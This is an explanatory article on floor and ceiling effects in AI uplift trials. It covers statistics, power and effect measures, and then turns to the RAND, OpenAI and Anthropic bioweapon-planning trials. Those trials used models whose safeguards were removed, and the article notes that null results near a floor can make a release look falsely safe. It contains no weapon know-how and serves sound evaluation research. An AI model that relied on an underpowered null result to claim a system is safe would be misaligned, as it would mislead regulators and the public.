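# Floor and ceiling effects in uplift studies: setting task difficulty so that a difference can be seen

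## What an uplift study measures, and what floors and ceilings are

An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomized, that measures how access to an AI system changes human performance on a task. Researchers give the system to one group of people, withhold it from a comparable group, and compare the results. If nearly everyone in both groups succeeds, or nearly everyone fails, the groups' scores will be similar even if the system helped. Crowding of scores at the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect, and crowding at the bottom is called a floor effect.

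Suppose that 200 people with a year of programming lessons take part in a trial. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to work with an AI assistant and 100 to work without it. Each person has an hour to repair a fault in a computer program. The researchers run the trial three times, changing only the fault, and we assume that nobody learns or tires between runs. In the easy run, the fault is a misspelled name, and an error message points to the line. 98 people repair it without the assistant and 99 with it. In the medium-difficulty run, the fault is a mistake in the program's logic, and 40 people repair it without the assistant and 60 with it. In the very hard run, the fault appears only occasionally, in a large system that none of the participants has seen before, and one person repairs it without the assistant and two with it.

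An evaluator who saw only the easy run or only the very hard run would find a gap of one person in a hundred, which luck could easily produce. The middling run has a gap of twenty in a hundred. The invented trial is not especially small. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them, and the median study had 110 participants.

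### The parts of the experiment

A trial compares groups called arms. People in the treated arm work with the AI, and people in the control arm work without it. Randomization assigns people to arms by chance, so the arms differ at the outset only by luck. Without it, the people who choose to use AI would tend to be more skilled or more motivated, and their better results would be weak evidence about the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 guidelines for such experiments, therefore treats random assignment as the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available. Because the estimate concerns availability, the basic comparison counts everyone in the treated arm, including anyone who hardly uses the assistant.

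The control condition is whatever the control arm has in place of the aid. Paskov and colleagues found that it varies widely. Some studies allow only a basic internet search, while others provide different software or even human experts. Since a good search engine already helps with many tasks, this choice affects the control arm's results and how much room is left for the AI to improve on them.

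The outcome measure is what the researchers record for each person, such as success or failure, a mark out of ten, or the time taken. The baseline is the control arm's performance on the study's own tasks, which was 40 percent in the middling run. But Paskov and colleagues use "baseline" to mean a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time, and many researchers use it for measurements they take before the trial starts.

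The name "uplift study" is slightly misleading, because the effect can be zero or negative.

### How scores pile up

Researchers observe a score and use it to infer the skill behind it, which is called the latent ability. Drawing on dictionary definitions, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, describe the ceiling effect as the bunching of scores near the upper limit, where the measure becomes insensitive to changes in the latent variable. In their formal version, the gain in score from a fixed increase in ability shrinks towards zero as the starting score nears the maximum. A floor effect works the same way near the minimum. The responsive range is the region between the two, where a change in ability produces a clear change in score.

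Researchers set the threshold for too much bunching by convention. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)*, a study of a questionnaire for patients with hand problems, applies a rule that a floor or ceiling effect is present if more than 15 percent of respondents have the lowest or highest possible score. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between two patients with the top score or show improvement in a patient who already has it. The rule does not transfer to a pass-or-fail task, where every participant gets either the lowest or the highest score, so researchers look at the success rate of each arm instead.

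Computer scientists have the same problem when they compare algorithms. If all the algorithms do well on the test problems, or all do badly, there is little evidence for choosing between them (*Ceiling and Floor Effects*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide). AI researchers call a test saturated when the best performers score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

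A task's difficulty depends on who attempts it. The fault that the beginners could barely handle might be routine for engineers who maintain that system, and their scores would then cluster near the maximum. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of experts working on tasks they already perform almost perfectly. AI access cannot raise their scores much, so a null result for them is not evidence about whether it helps novices.

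A study can show an effect even when its control arm is at the floor. If none of 100 unaided people succeed and 30 of 100 aided people do, the effect is obvious. The floor hides an effect when the aid is too weak, relative to the task, to lift the treated arm off the floor as well. A high baseline, by contrast, always limits the effect a study can measure. If 95 percent of unaided people succeed, even a perfect aid can add only five percentage points.

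### Limits of the instrument and real limits

Scores can cluster because the test can't detect the differences between people, or because the people don't differ. For example, if many people's reaction times cluster at the same minimum, the stopwatch may be too coarse, or their nerves and muscles may be unable to respond any faster. A finer stopwatch would spread the times out in the first case but not in the second.

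In the very hard run, the assistant may well have helped people find the part of the system that contained the fault, but the scores don't show this progress because the pass-or-fail mark counts only finished repairs. This is a limit of the measure, and the researchers could reduce it by giving credit for milestones, which are defined intermediate steps towards the whole task. Lenient marking creates the same kind of limit at the top, because two repairs can both pass even though one is much better. If the repair instead depended on deleted records that no assistant could supply, the floor would be real. A real ceiling exists where people already do the job without error, so an aid has nothing left to improve.

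Whether a row of zeros is a defect depends on the research question. If the question is whether beginners with this assistant can complete the whole repair, zero successes among 100 people answers it, but inexactly, because that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. If the question is whether the assistant makes beginners any better at this kind of work, zeros in both arms don't answer it. The treated arm would score zero whether its participants nearly finished the repair or never got started, and that difference matters a good deal for predicting what a slightly better model would do.

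A null result can also arise when scores are not crowded at the floor or ceiling. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists a threat called "demand-supply mismatch", in which researchers test a coding assistant on creative problems that it handles poorly. The arms may then have similar scores in the middle of the scale, and the correct conclusion is that this assistant does not help with these tasks.

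When a study finds no difference, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether there was no effect or a ceiling hid it. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a dispute about this in psychology. In 2008 Schnall reported that people who had been reading words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly than people who had read neutral words. Other researchers repeated the experiment with the same materials and found no difference. Schnall replied that no difference could appear because large shares of both groups had given the most extreme rating. Her critics reanalysed the data without the extreme values, with rank-based tests and with a model designed for cut-off scales, and still found no significant effect. One of them simulated the replication with its ceiling in place and estimated that it had a 70 to 84 percent chance of detecting the original effect. Scores crowded at the ceiling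 are therefore a reason to doubt a null result, but they don't prove that there was an effect.

### Measuring the difference

The three runs of the invented trial give these counts, with 100 people in each arm.

| Run | Control arm: succeeded / failed | Treated arm: succeeded / failed | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 / 2 | 99 / 1 | 1 point | 1.01 | 2.02 |
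| Middling | 40 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 20 points | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Very hard | 1 / 99 | 2 / 98 | 1 point | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The absolute difference is the treated arm's success rate minus the control arm's, in percentage points. The risk ratio is the treated arm's success rate divided by the control arm's. ("Risk" is the medical word for the share of people to whom something happens, good or bad.) The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio is the treated arm's odds divided by the control arm's. For the middling run, the odds ratio is 60/40 divided by 40/60, or 2.25.

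Risk and odds are nearly equal when an event is rare but far apart when it is common. Cochrane (2022), an organization that reviews medical evidence, illustrates this with coffee drinkers. If 5 people in 65 have a headache, the risk is 0.077 and the odds are 0.083. If 130 people in 165 are still awake, the risk is 0.79 and the odds are 3.71.

Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, sort such quantities into difference measures and ratio measures, and the choice affects how large the effects in the table appear. The assistant doubles the success rate on the very hard task and raises it by one percent in relative terms on the easy task, though one extra person succeeded in each case. *What's the Risk* makes a similar criticism of medical reporting, because a risk ratio of 2 can describe a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from 45 to 90 percent.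 The odds ratio stays near 2 throughout the table because the invented figures assume that the assistant roughly doubles the odds at every level of difficulty.

Any estimate from a sample is uncertain, and a confidence interval expresses how uncertain. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe it as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than those outside it, if the assumptions of the analysis hold. If researchers calculate many 95 percent intervals and the assumptions hold each time, about 95 percent of the intervals will contain the true effect. For the middling run, the interval around the 20-point difference is about 6 to 34 points. For the easy and very hard runs, the interval is about −2 to 4 points, though the standard formula used to calculate it is only rough when so few people fail or succeed.

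Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the success rates in the table are the true ones, a trial with 100 people per arm has roughly 80 percent power on the medium-difficulty task and less than 10 percent on either of the others. Small samples also lower power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that 30 people per arm give less than 20 percent power to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. That figure is consistent with the paper's strict significance threshold of 0.005. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the power would be about a third.

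### Which kinds of validity suffer

Methodologists in the tradition of the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguish four kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it stands for. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the observed difference. External validity concerns whether the finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. Statistical conclusion validity holds when an adequate analysis of the data supports the conclusions (García-Pérez, 2012, *Statistical Conclusion Validity*).

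A badly chosen task difficulty most directly harms statistical conclusion validity. *A Simulation Study of Threats to Validity in Quasi-Experimental Designs* lists both low power and a restricted range of scores as threats to it. Construct validity also suffers, because a score stuck at the end of its scale no longer tracks the ability it should represent. External validity suffers too if readers apply a null result from a very hard task to easier tasks on which the aid would have helped.

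*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead lists floor and ceiling effects as threats to internal validity. This fits poorly with its own definition of internal validity as the question of what caused an observed difference. The very hard run has no problem of that kind, since people were assigned at random, nobody dropped out, and the assistant is the only systematic difference between the arms. Yet the run still can't show whether the assistant makes people better at repairing programs.

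### Null results and release decisions

According to Paskov and colleagues, uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about whether and how to deploy AI models. When the concern is misuse, a finding of "no significant uplift" sounds reassuring. A result is conventionally called significant if its *P* value is 0.05 or less. The *P* value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. Greenland and colleagues say it is an error to conclude from a larger *P* value that there is no effect, because such a value often means only that the data cannot distinguish among many competing hypotheses.

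They advise readers to look at the confidence interval, but near a floor the interval can mislead. The interval for the very hard run, from −2 to 4 points, looks like good evidence that the assistant adds little, but it is narrow because hardly anyone succeeds in either arm. The interval for the odds ratio in the same run goes from about 0.2 to 23, which is compatible with the assistant seriously harming performance or greatly improving it. In their simulations, Šimkovic and Träuble found occasional cases in which conclusions became both more biased and more certain as the floor or ceiling effect grew. The problem extended to equivalence tests, which researchers use to show that two groups differ by less than a set margin. With a margin of five points, the very hard run would pass such a test, and the developer could report that people perform equivalently with and without the assistant,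 even though the same assistant raises the success rate from 40 to 60 percent on the middling task.

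## How task difficulty changes the size of a measured difference

In the invented trial, the assistant roughly doubled the odds of success on every fault, but the gap between the arms was 20 points on one fault and one point on each of the others. A standard model from test theory explains this pattern and gives the baseline at which a trial is most likely to detect an effect.

### A model of success and failure

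Test designers use item response theory to separate how able a person is from how hard a question is. In its simplest form, which *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) sets out before comparing people and AI systems at question answering, the probability of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. If θ is the person's ability, b is the task's difficulty and p is the probability of success, then

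p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Plotted against ability, p follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The same formula can be rearranged as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b.

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Each extra unit of ability adds one unit of log-odds, but the increase in p depends on the starting point. One unit raises p from 50 to 73 percent, or from 95 to 98 percent.

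Suppose that an aid adds a fixed amount d to everyone's log-odds. If p₀ is the success rate without the aid and p₁ the rate with it, then

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + d.

Adding d to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^d, so the odds ratio is e^d at every level of difficulty. An aid that doubles the odds has d = 0.69.

When d is small, the change in p is d multiplied by the slope of the curve, and the slope is p(1 − p). This gives

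p₁ − p₀ ≈ p₀(1 − p₀)d.

The product p₀(1 − p₀) is 0.25 at a baseline of 50 percent, 0.09 at 90 percent and about 0.02 at 2 or 98 percent. An aid with d = 0.1 therefore adds 2.5 percentage points at a baseline of 50 percent, 0.9 points at 90 percent, 0.2 points at 2 or 98 percent, and nothing at 0 or 100 percent.

Test theorists arrive at the same product when they ask how much a question reveals about the person answering it. They define an item's information as the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the score. For a pass-or-fail item the slope and the variance are both p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p) as well. A question that a person has a 2 percent chance of answering correctly has about one thirteenth of the information of a question at 50 percent, and a test would need 13 such questions to measure that person's ability as precisely as one well-matched question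 does. (On multiple-choice tests, guessing lifts the bottom of the curve to the chance level, which narrows the useful range.)

### The best baseline for a given aid

The approximation suggests a baseline of one half, but it ignores the room that the treated arm needs. Imagine making a very hard task gradually easier. Both arms improve, and the gap between them widens for as long as the treated arm improves faster. It stops widening when the two arms are at equally steep points on the curve, which happens when

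p₁(1 − p₁) = p₀(1 − p₀).

Since p₁ is larger than p₀, this requires p₁ = 1 − p₀, so the two arms sit at equal distances on either side of one half. The odds ratio (OR) is then ((1 − p₀) / p₀)², and solving for the baseline gives

p₀ = 1 / (1 + √OR).

The stronger the aid, the harder the task should be for unaided people. For an odds ratio of 2, the best baseline is 41 percent, and the treated arm reaches 59 percent, a gap of 17 percentage points. For an odds ratio of 4, the best baseline is 33 percent, and the treated arm reaches 67 percent. For an odds ratio of 10, the best baseline is 24 percent. The middling run in the invented trial had an odds ratio of 2.25 and a baseline of 40 percent, which is exactly the best baseline for that ratio.

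Researchers don't have to hit the optimal baseline exactly. With an odds ratio of 2, any baseline between 19 and 68 percent keeps at least three quarters of the largest possible gap, and any between 11 and 81 percent keeps at least half.

A baseline near the middle can still be misleading if the people in an arm differ greatly in their chance of success. Suppose that half of them have a 10 percent chance and the other half a 90 percent chance. The arm's baseline is 50 percent, but nobody in it is near the steep part of the curve. An aid that doubles each person's odds raises the two halves to 18 and 95 percent, so the arm's average rises by only 6.5 points, compared with 16.7 points if everyone had started at 50 percent. The odds ratio calculated from the arms' totals is 1.3, even though each person's odds doubled.

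### How many people a trial needs

A smaller difference requires a larger trial. The usual approximation for the number of people per arm, at a two-sided significance threshold of 5 percent and with 80 percent power, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal distribution's values for the threshold and the power. The second bracket adds the variances of the two arms without pooling them. The table applies the formula to a single aid that doubles the odds of success, on tasks of different difficulty.

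| Control arm | Treated arm | Difference in points | Risk ratio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 | 1.96 | 1,218 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 1.90 | 513 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 1.82 | 280 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 1.67 | 169 |
| 41% | 58.6% | 17.2 | 1.41 | 130 |
| 60% | 75.0% | 15.0 | 1.25 | 150 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 1.11 | 258 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 1.05 | 490 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 1.03 | 959 |
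| 98% | 99.0% | 1.0 | 1.01 | 2,371 |

A trial with 130 people per arm has an 80 percent chance of detecting this aid on the best-matched task. The same trial has about a 15 percent chance on the task with a 2 percent baseline and about a 10 percent chance on the task with a 98 percent baseline. Researchers would report no significant effect in most trials on these two tasks, even though the aid works just as well as it does on the best-matched task.

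A ceiling shrinks the measured difference more than a floor does when the baseline is equally far from the end of the scale. The aid moves the treated arm towards the steep part of the curve from a 2 percent baseline, but further onto the flat part from a 98 percent baseline. The difference at 98 percent is therefore half as large, and the trial has to be about twice the size.

The figures at the extremes are rough, as were the confidence intervals for the easy and very hard runs, because so few people succeed on the hardest tasks or fail on the easiest. Even with 1,218 people per arm, the control arm in the first row would have only about 24 successes. A standard correction for successes coming in whole numbers adds 8 or 9 percent to every row, which raises the first and last figures to about 1,320 and 2,570. Misjudging the baseline is a worse problem. If the control arm's true success rate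 is 1 percent when the researchers expected 2 percent, they need about 2,400 people per arm. If it is 20 percent instead of the expected 41 percent, they need 169 per arm instead of the planned 130.

Few uplift studies are large enough even for the easiest row. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With that many people split evenly between two arms and scored as pass or fail, a trial has 80 percent power only if the odds ratio is at least about 2.9, and only at the best baseline, where the aid raises success from 37 to 63 percent. The stricter 0.005 significance level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel causal claims raises the requirement from 130 people per arm to 220.

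*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this kind of calculation. After attempting to run volunteers through a test protocol, the team concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing do not make sense for uplift studies. They prefer a rich description of how the AI changes what people do, and argue that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs a single unambiguous answer. A description can record things that a pass-or-fail score leaves out, such as where people got stuck. But uplift studies already inform release decisions, and a description of a few volunteers cannot establish how much of their success was due to the AI. A descriptive study also needs a suitable task, because there is little to describe if everyone fails at the first step.

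Scores with several levels can hide an effect in the same way. *Routing Cybersecurity Awareness Training by FFM Personality Trait* (2026) compared ordinary security training with training matched to each person's personality. Everyone in the matched group scored either 30 or 40 on a four-question test, and their scores had about a quarter of the variance of the other group's. The paper concludes that the test understated the advantage of matching and that a harder test would probably show a larger effect. This is plausible for the difference in marks but less certain for an effect size in standard deviations, because crowding at the top also shrinks the standard deviation that researchers divide by.

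### Large ratios from small baselines

A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the risk ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline success rate. An aid that raises success to 100 percent therefore has a risk ratio of 2 if the baseline is 50 percent, but 50 if the baseline is 2 percent.

This limit matters because some researchers want to make the ratio the main measure of uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing people's performance with the AI by their performance without it. They argue that this ratio is easy to understand and can be compared across tasks and fields because it has no units. They also recommend samples large enough to give 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern (for example, a ratio of 5 or more), because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

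The claim of comparability does not hold for success rates. A ratio of 5 is impossible whenever the baseline is above 20 percent. If 40 percent of people complete a task unaided, an AI that enabled everyone to complete it would produce a ratio of only 2.5, below the suggested level of concern. Where a fivefold increase is possible, the strength of the aid it represents varies greatly with the baseline. The odds ratio is 5.4 for a rise from 2 to 10 percent, 9 for a rise from 10 to 50 percent, and infinite for a rise from 20 to 100 percent. The sample size needed to detect a fivefold increase also varies. At 95 percent power, the formula above requires about 28 people per arm for a rise from 10 to 50 percent, 223 for a rise from 2 to 10 percent, and 467 for a rise from 1 to 5 percent.

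The measure breaks down when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the ratio's denominator is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a novel capability that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable if unaided people truly cannot do the task, but a control arm with no successes doesn't establish this. Suppose each arm has 20 people, the true success rate is 3 percent in both, and the AI is useless. There is about a one in four chance that nobody in the control arm succeeds and at least one person in the treated arm does, in which case the study would report infinite uplift.

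The ratio is useful if the danger depends on how many people can carry out an attack. An AI that raises their share from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doubles the number of dangerous people, which is easy to miss when the result is reported as a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The ratio also has no upper limit for measures without a maximum score, such as items completed per hour. For success rates near the floor, however, the baseline in the denominator may depend on the successes of one or two people.

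### When experts seem to gain less than novices

Many researchers study who benefits most from an aid. In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of one factor, such as having the AI, depends on another, such as experience. A task that is too easy or too hard for some participants can make an interaction appear even when the aid helps everyone equally.

Suppose AI doubles the odds of success for novices and experts alike. On a fairly easy task, novices go from 40 to 57 percent and experts from 95 to 97 percent. The novices gain 17 points and the experts about 2, and a reader might conclude that AI helps novices seven times as much. On a much harder task, the same experts go from 40 to 57 percent and the same novices from about 2 to about 4 percent, so AI appears to help experts far more. On the easier task, a trial with 200 people in each of the four groups (novices and experts,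 with and without AI) would have about an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two gains in percentage points.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the general argument using memory experiments. In his hypothetical example, people in two conditions recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because forgetting is a loss of information stored in memory, while the data are probabilities of a correct response, and the researcher seldom knows how one translates into the other. Loftus drew four possible translations. Under two of them, people forgot faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under the third, they forgot equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, they forgot more slowly in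 the condition with the larger drop.

He concluded that if the translation is only known to rise steadily, or to be S-shaped, an interaction can be interpreted only when the order of the conditions reverses. An aid that helped novices and harmed experts would meet this test, but one that helped both groups by different numbers of points and left the experts ahead would not. Researchers who know the exact translation can avoid the problem by converting their data. The logistic model offers such a conversion, but the conclusion then depends on how accurate the model is.

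Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use a 100-kilometre drive to show that equal differences on one scale can be unequal on another, though neither scale is wrong. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves about 14. They also warn that a test has very little power to detect a change in a group that is at chance or at the ceiling. If one group improves and such a group does not change at all, the result is weaker evidence of an interaction than it looks. In 88 articles from the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant two-by-two interactions, only four of which were of the type that no change of scale can remove.

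A larger sample does not prevent false interactions caused by the choice of scale. In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated thousands of data sets in which two factors affected a yes-or-no outcome but did not interact on the log-odds scale. They analysed the data with an ordinary linear model, which works in percentage points. When the overall success rate was near 50 percent, the model produced about the expected number of false interactions. When the rate was about 88 percent, it produced far too many, and larger samples produced even more because they measured the same distortion more precisely. Logistic regression, which works in log-odds, kept the correct error rate, partly because the simulated data came from a logistic model. Domingue and colleagues also describe a real study of genetic risk, trauma and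 depression in which the linear analysis found a significant interaction and the logistic analysis did not.

A floor can also hide a real interaction. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, participants studied material two, four or six times and took tests after delays of up to a week. After a week, 9 of the 20 people who had studied it twice scored zero. The paper acknowledges that this floor may have hidden faster forgetting among those who had learned less, which would contradict its title.

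A difference in percentage points is still an accurate description. A manager who has a limited number of AI licences and wants as many extra completed tasks as possible should give them to the group that gains the most points on the tasks at hand. But a larger gain for novices on those tasks does not show that the AI suits novices better in general, or that the pattern will hold on harder work. Results that go against the compression are more informative, because a flattening curve cannot explain them. An example would be experts who already succeed 90 percent of the time gaining more points than novices who succeed 60 percent of the time.

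### Aids that do not shift everyone equally

All the calculations so far assume that the aid adds the same d for every person and every task. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, provide evidence against this. They fitted an item response model to data from 667 people, estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI separately, and found that the two abilities were distinct. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the model with separate abilities predicted the data better by about five standard errors. People who were good at inferring what others think and know did better with the AI but not alone. The estimated benefit of the AI was zero for users who scored zero on this skill, but the interval around that estimate was wide.

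So d varies between people. It also seems to vary with ability and difficulty, since *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports that less able users received the largest boost and that AI helped most on difficult tasks. This counts against a fixed shift only if the boost is measured in log-odds, because the fixed-shift model already predicts a larger percentage-point gain for weaker users on fairly easy tasks. People who gained more on problems that the AI could solve also tended to gain more on problems that it could not, with a correlation of 0.80. This favours a shift that is at least stable within a person. People who merely passed on the AI's answers would not show that pattern.

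An aid may also work by removing one decisive obstacle. Suppose a task requires people to read instructions in a language that few of them know and then carry them out, which most people can do. A translation tool removes the first difficulty entirely but does not help with the second. If a share o of people can get past the obstacle unaided, and a share r of those who get past it finish the job, the baseline is o × r and the treated arm's success rate is r. The difference, r(1 − o), is largest when nobody can get past the obstacle alone, so the best baseline is zero. Researchers who followed the 41 percent rule would choose a task on which the tool looks weaker than it is.

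If the aid makes one step easier without removing it, the measured difference depends on how hard the other steps are. Suppose the aid raises the success rate on one step from 50 to 80 percent. If everyone can do the rest of the task, the success rate on the whole task also rises from 50 to 80 percent. If only one person in ten can do the rest, it rises from 5 to 8 percent. The risk ratio is 1.6 in both cases, but the odds ratio falls from 4 to about 1.7. In this situation, a researcher would do best to keep the assisted step hard and make the other steps easy.

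A third possibility is that the AI does the work itself, so that a fixed share of the people who would have failed now succeed. The gain is then proportional to the number who would have failed, and is again largest when the baseline success rate is zero, provided that the AI performs equally well on harder tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies include a condition in which the AI attempts the task alone. This would help to identify such a case.

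These accounts can give the same result for one task even when their predictions for another are far apart. The table starts from the middling run, where the assistant raised success from 40 to 60 percent, and shows what each account predicts for tasks with other baselines.

| What stays constant | Treated arm at a 5% baseline | At a 40% baseline | At a 90% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 2.25 | 10.6% | 60% | 95.3% |
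| Risk ratio of 1.5 | 7.5% | 60% | Impossible (135%) |
| One third of failures rescued | 36.7% | 60% | 93.3% |

A trial on the middling task alone cannot distinguish between these accounts, so it is weak evidence of how much the assistant would help on a task that 5 percent of people can do unaided. A second trial, on the harder task, would separate a rescue effect from the other two quite easily, because 37 percent is far from 11 percent. Distinguishing a constant odds ratio from a constant risk ratio on that task would require well over a thousand people.

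## Written plans graded by experts: RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic

By 2023, testers had shown that they could get language models to discuss biological weapons, but nobody knew whether the answers were more useful than an internet search. That October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to test whether people could use their most advanced systems to produce biological or nuclear weapons, although the field had no established method for such tests. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, and at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic all adopted the same basic design. Participants write a plan, or answer questions, about a biological threat, some using an AI model and the internet and the rest using only the internet. Experts then grade the written work against a rubric, a list of marking criteria, and nobody carries out the plans.

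A rubric's partial marks, like credit for milestones, can record progress towards a complete plan. How well they do so depends on the control arm's baseline score and how the marks are added up.

### Two null results from January 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported a trial with 12 main teams of three people, who played malicious groups planning an attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet and one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (fully achievable). The viability score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product).

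The four teams without a model had an average viability score of 3.52, and the eight teams with one averaged 3.30 (*P* = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack.

The scale had room to show a difference, since the control teams scored between 2.99 and 4.32, well below the maximum. Scores across the 12 teams ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, and three extra teams widened that range. Two of them, with little experience of biology or language models, scored 1.25 and 2.12, and the third, skilled in using language models, scored 5.24. Fewer experts marked that last plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The experts could evidently distinguish bad plans from less bad ones, so the null result is not a simple floor effect.

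The larger problem was the small number of teams. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of having a model, calculated from the 12 published scores, runs from about −1.2 to 0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. But one point is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, and a true effect of that size would have produced a significant result only about half the time. The models would have had to raise scores by about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

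The geometric mean also hid some of the differences between plans. In one scenario, a team with a model scored 4.50 for operational feasibility and 1.25 for biological feasibility, while the control team scored 3.00 and 4.25. With a biological score of 1.25, the extra 1.5 operational points raise the viability score by 0.44. With a biological score of 4.25, they would have raised it by 0.80. Multiplying the scores is reasonable because an attack needs both parts to work, but when one part is near the floor, the combined score responds less to improvement in the other.

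If the trial had been scored pass or fail, its results would have been at the floor. No plan reached 7, the lowest score the experts' scale labelled satisfactory, so there would have been zero successes in four teams and zero in eight. Zero in eight is consistent with a true success rate as high as 31 percent. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their participants' inexperience or the limits of the study design could have produced a null result whatever the models were capable of. They also said they had not measured how far short the models fell. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, which made it a weaker aid than it would have been without safeguards.

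OpenAI published a larger trial in the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). In it, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university biology course each answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a threat. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which had involved GPT-4.

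GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41. None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests to limit false alarms. OpenAI had five measures (the three scores, time taken and self-rated difficulty), five questions and two groups, and correcting for all 50 combinations would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test at 0.001 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 at 0.05.

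OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test. It argued that strict corrections for multiple tests suit this kind of research poorly because, like Vaccaro and colleagues, it considered a missed danger worse than a false alarm. The argument is sound, but it would still be unsound to choose total accuracy as the main outcome after seeing the results. A team can avoid most of the correction by naming one main outcome beforehand.

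As in the RAND trial, most answers were not near the top of the scale. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on accuracy, except on the question about generating ideas. Only a 10 counted as successful completion, so an analysis of full successes would have been at the floor on the other four questions. OpenAI therefore also counted scores of 8 or more. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost all questions, but again the differences were not statistically significant. Even at the most favorable baseline pass rate, a pass-or-fail comparison with 25 people per arm has 80 percent power only if the gap is at least about 37 percentage points.

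OpenAI's marking rule may also have compressed the lower scores. A participant who missed an early step got no marks for more advanced steps in the same part of the answer. This reflects how a real procedure would fail, but it gives no credit for help with the later steps. Innovation scores were low in both arms, and OpenAI suggested that people had used methods they knew to work. If so, the low scores reflect what the questions required and don't show whether GPT-4 can help people be inventive.

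OpenAI ran a similar trial for its next major model, GPT-4o, and again rated the biological risk as low. Later in 2024 it reported that o1-preview gave trained experts a significant advantage over Google, and it raised its risk rating to medium, according to the critique *OpenAI says o1-preview can't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons*.

### A large difference in 2025

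Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' capabilities and safety tests, describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans using a detailed rubric. The table shows the results alongside those of the RAND trial.

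| Trial | Participants | Score without AI | Score with AI | Complete plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
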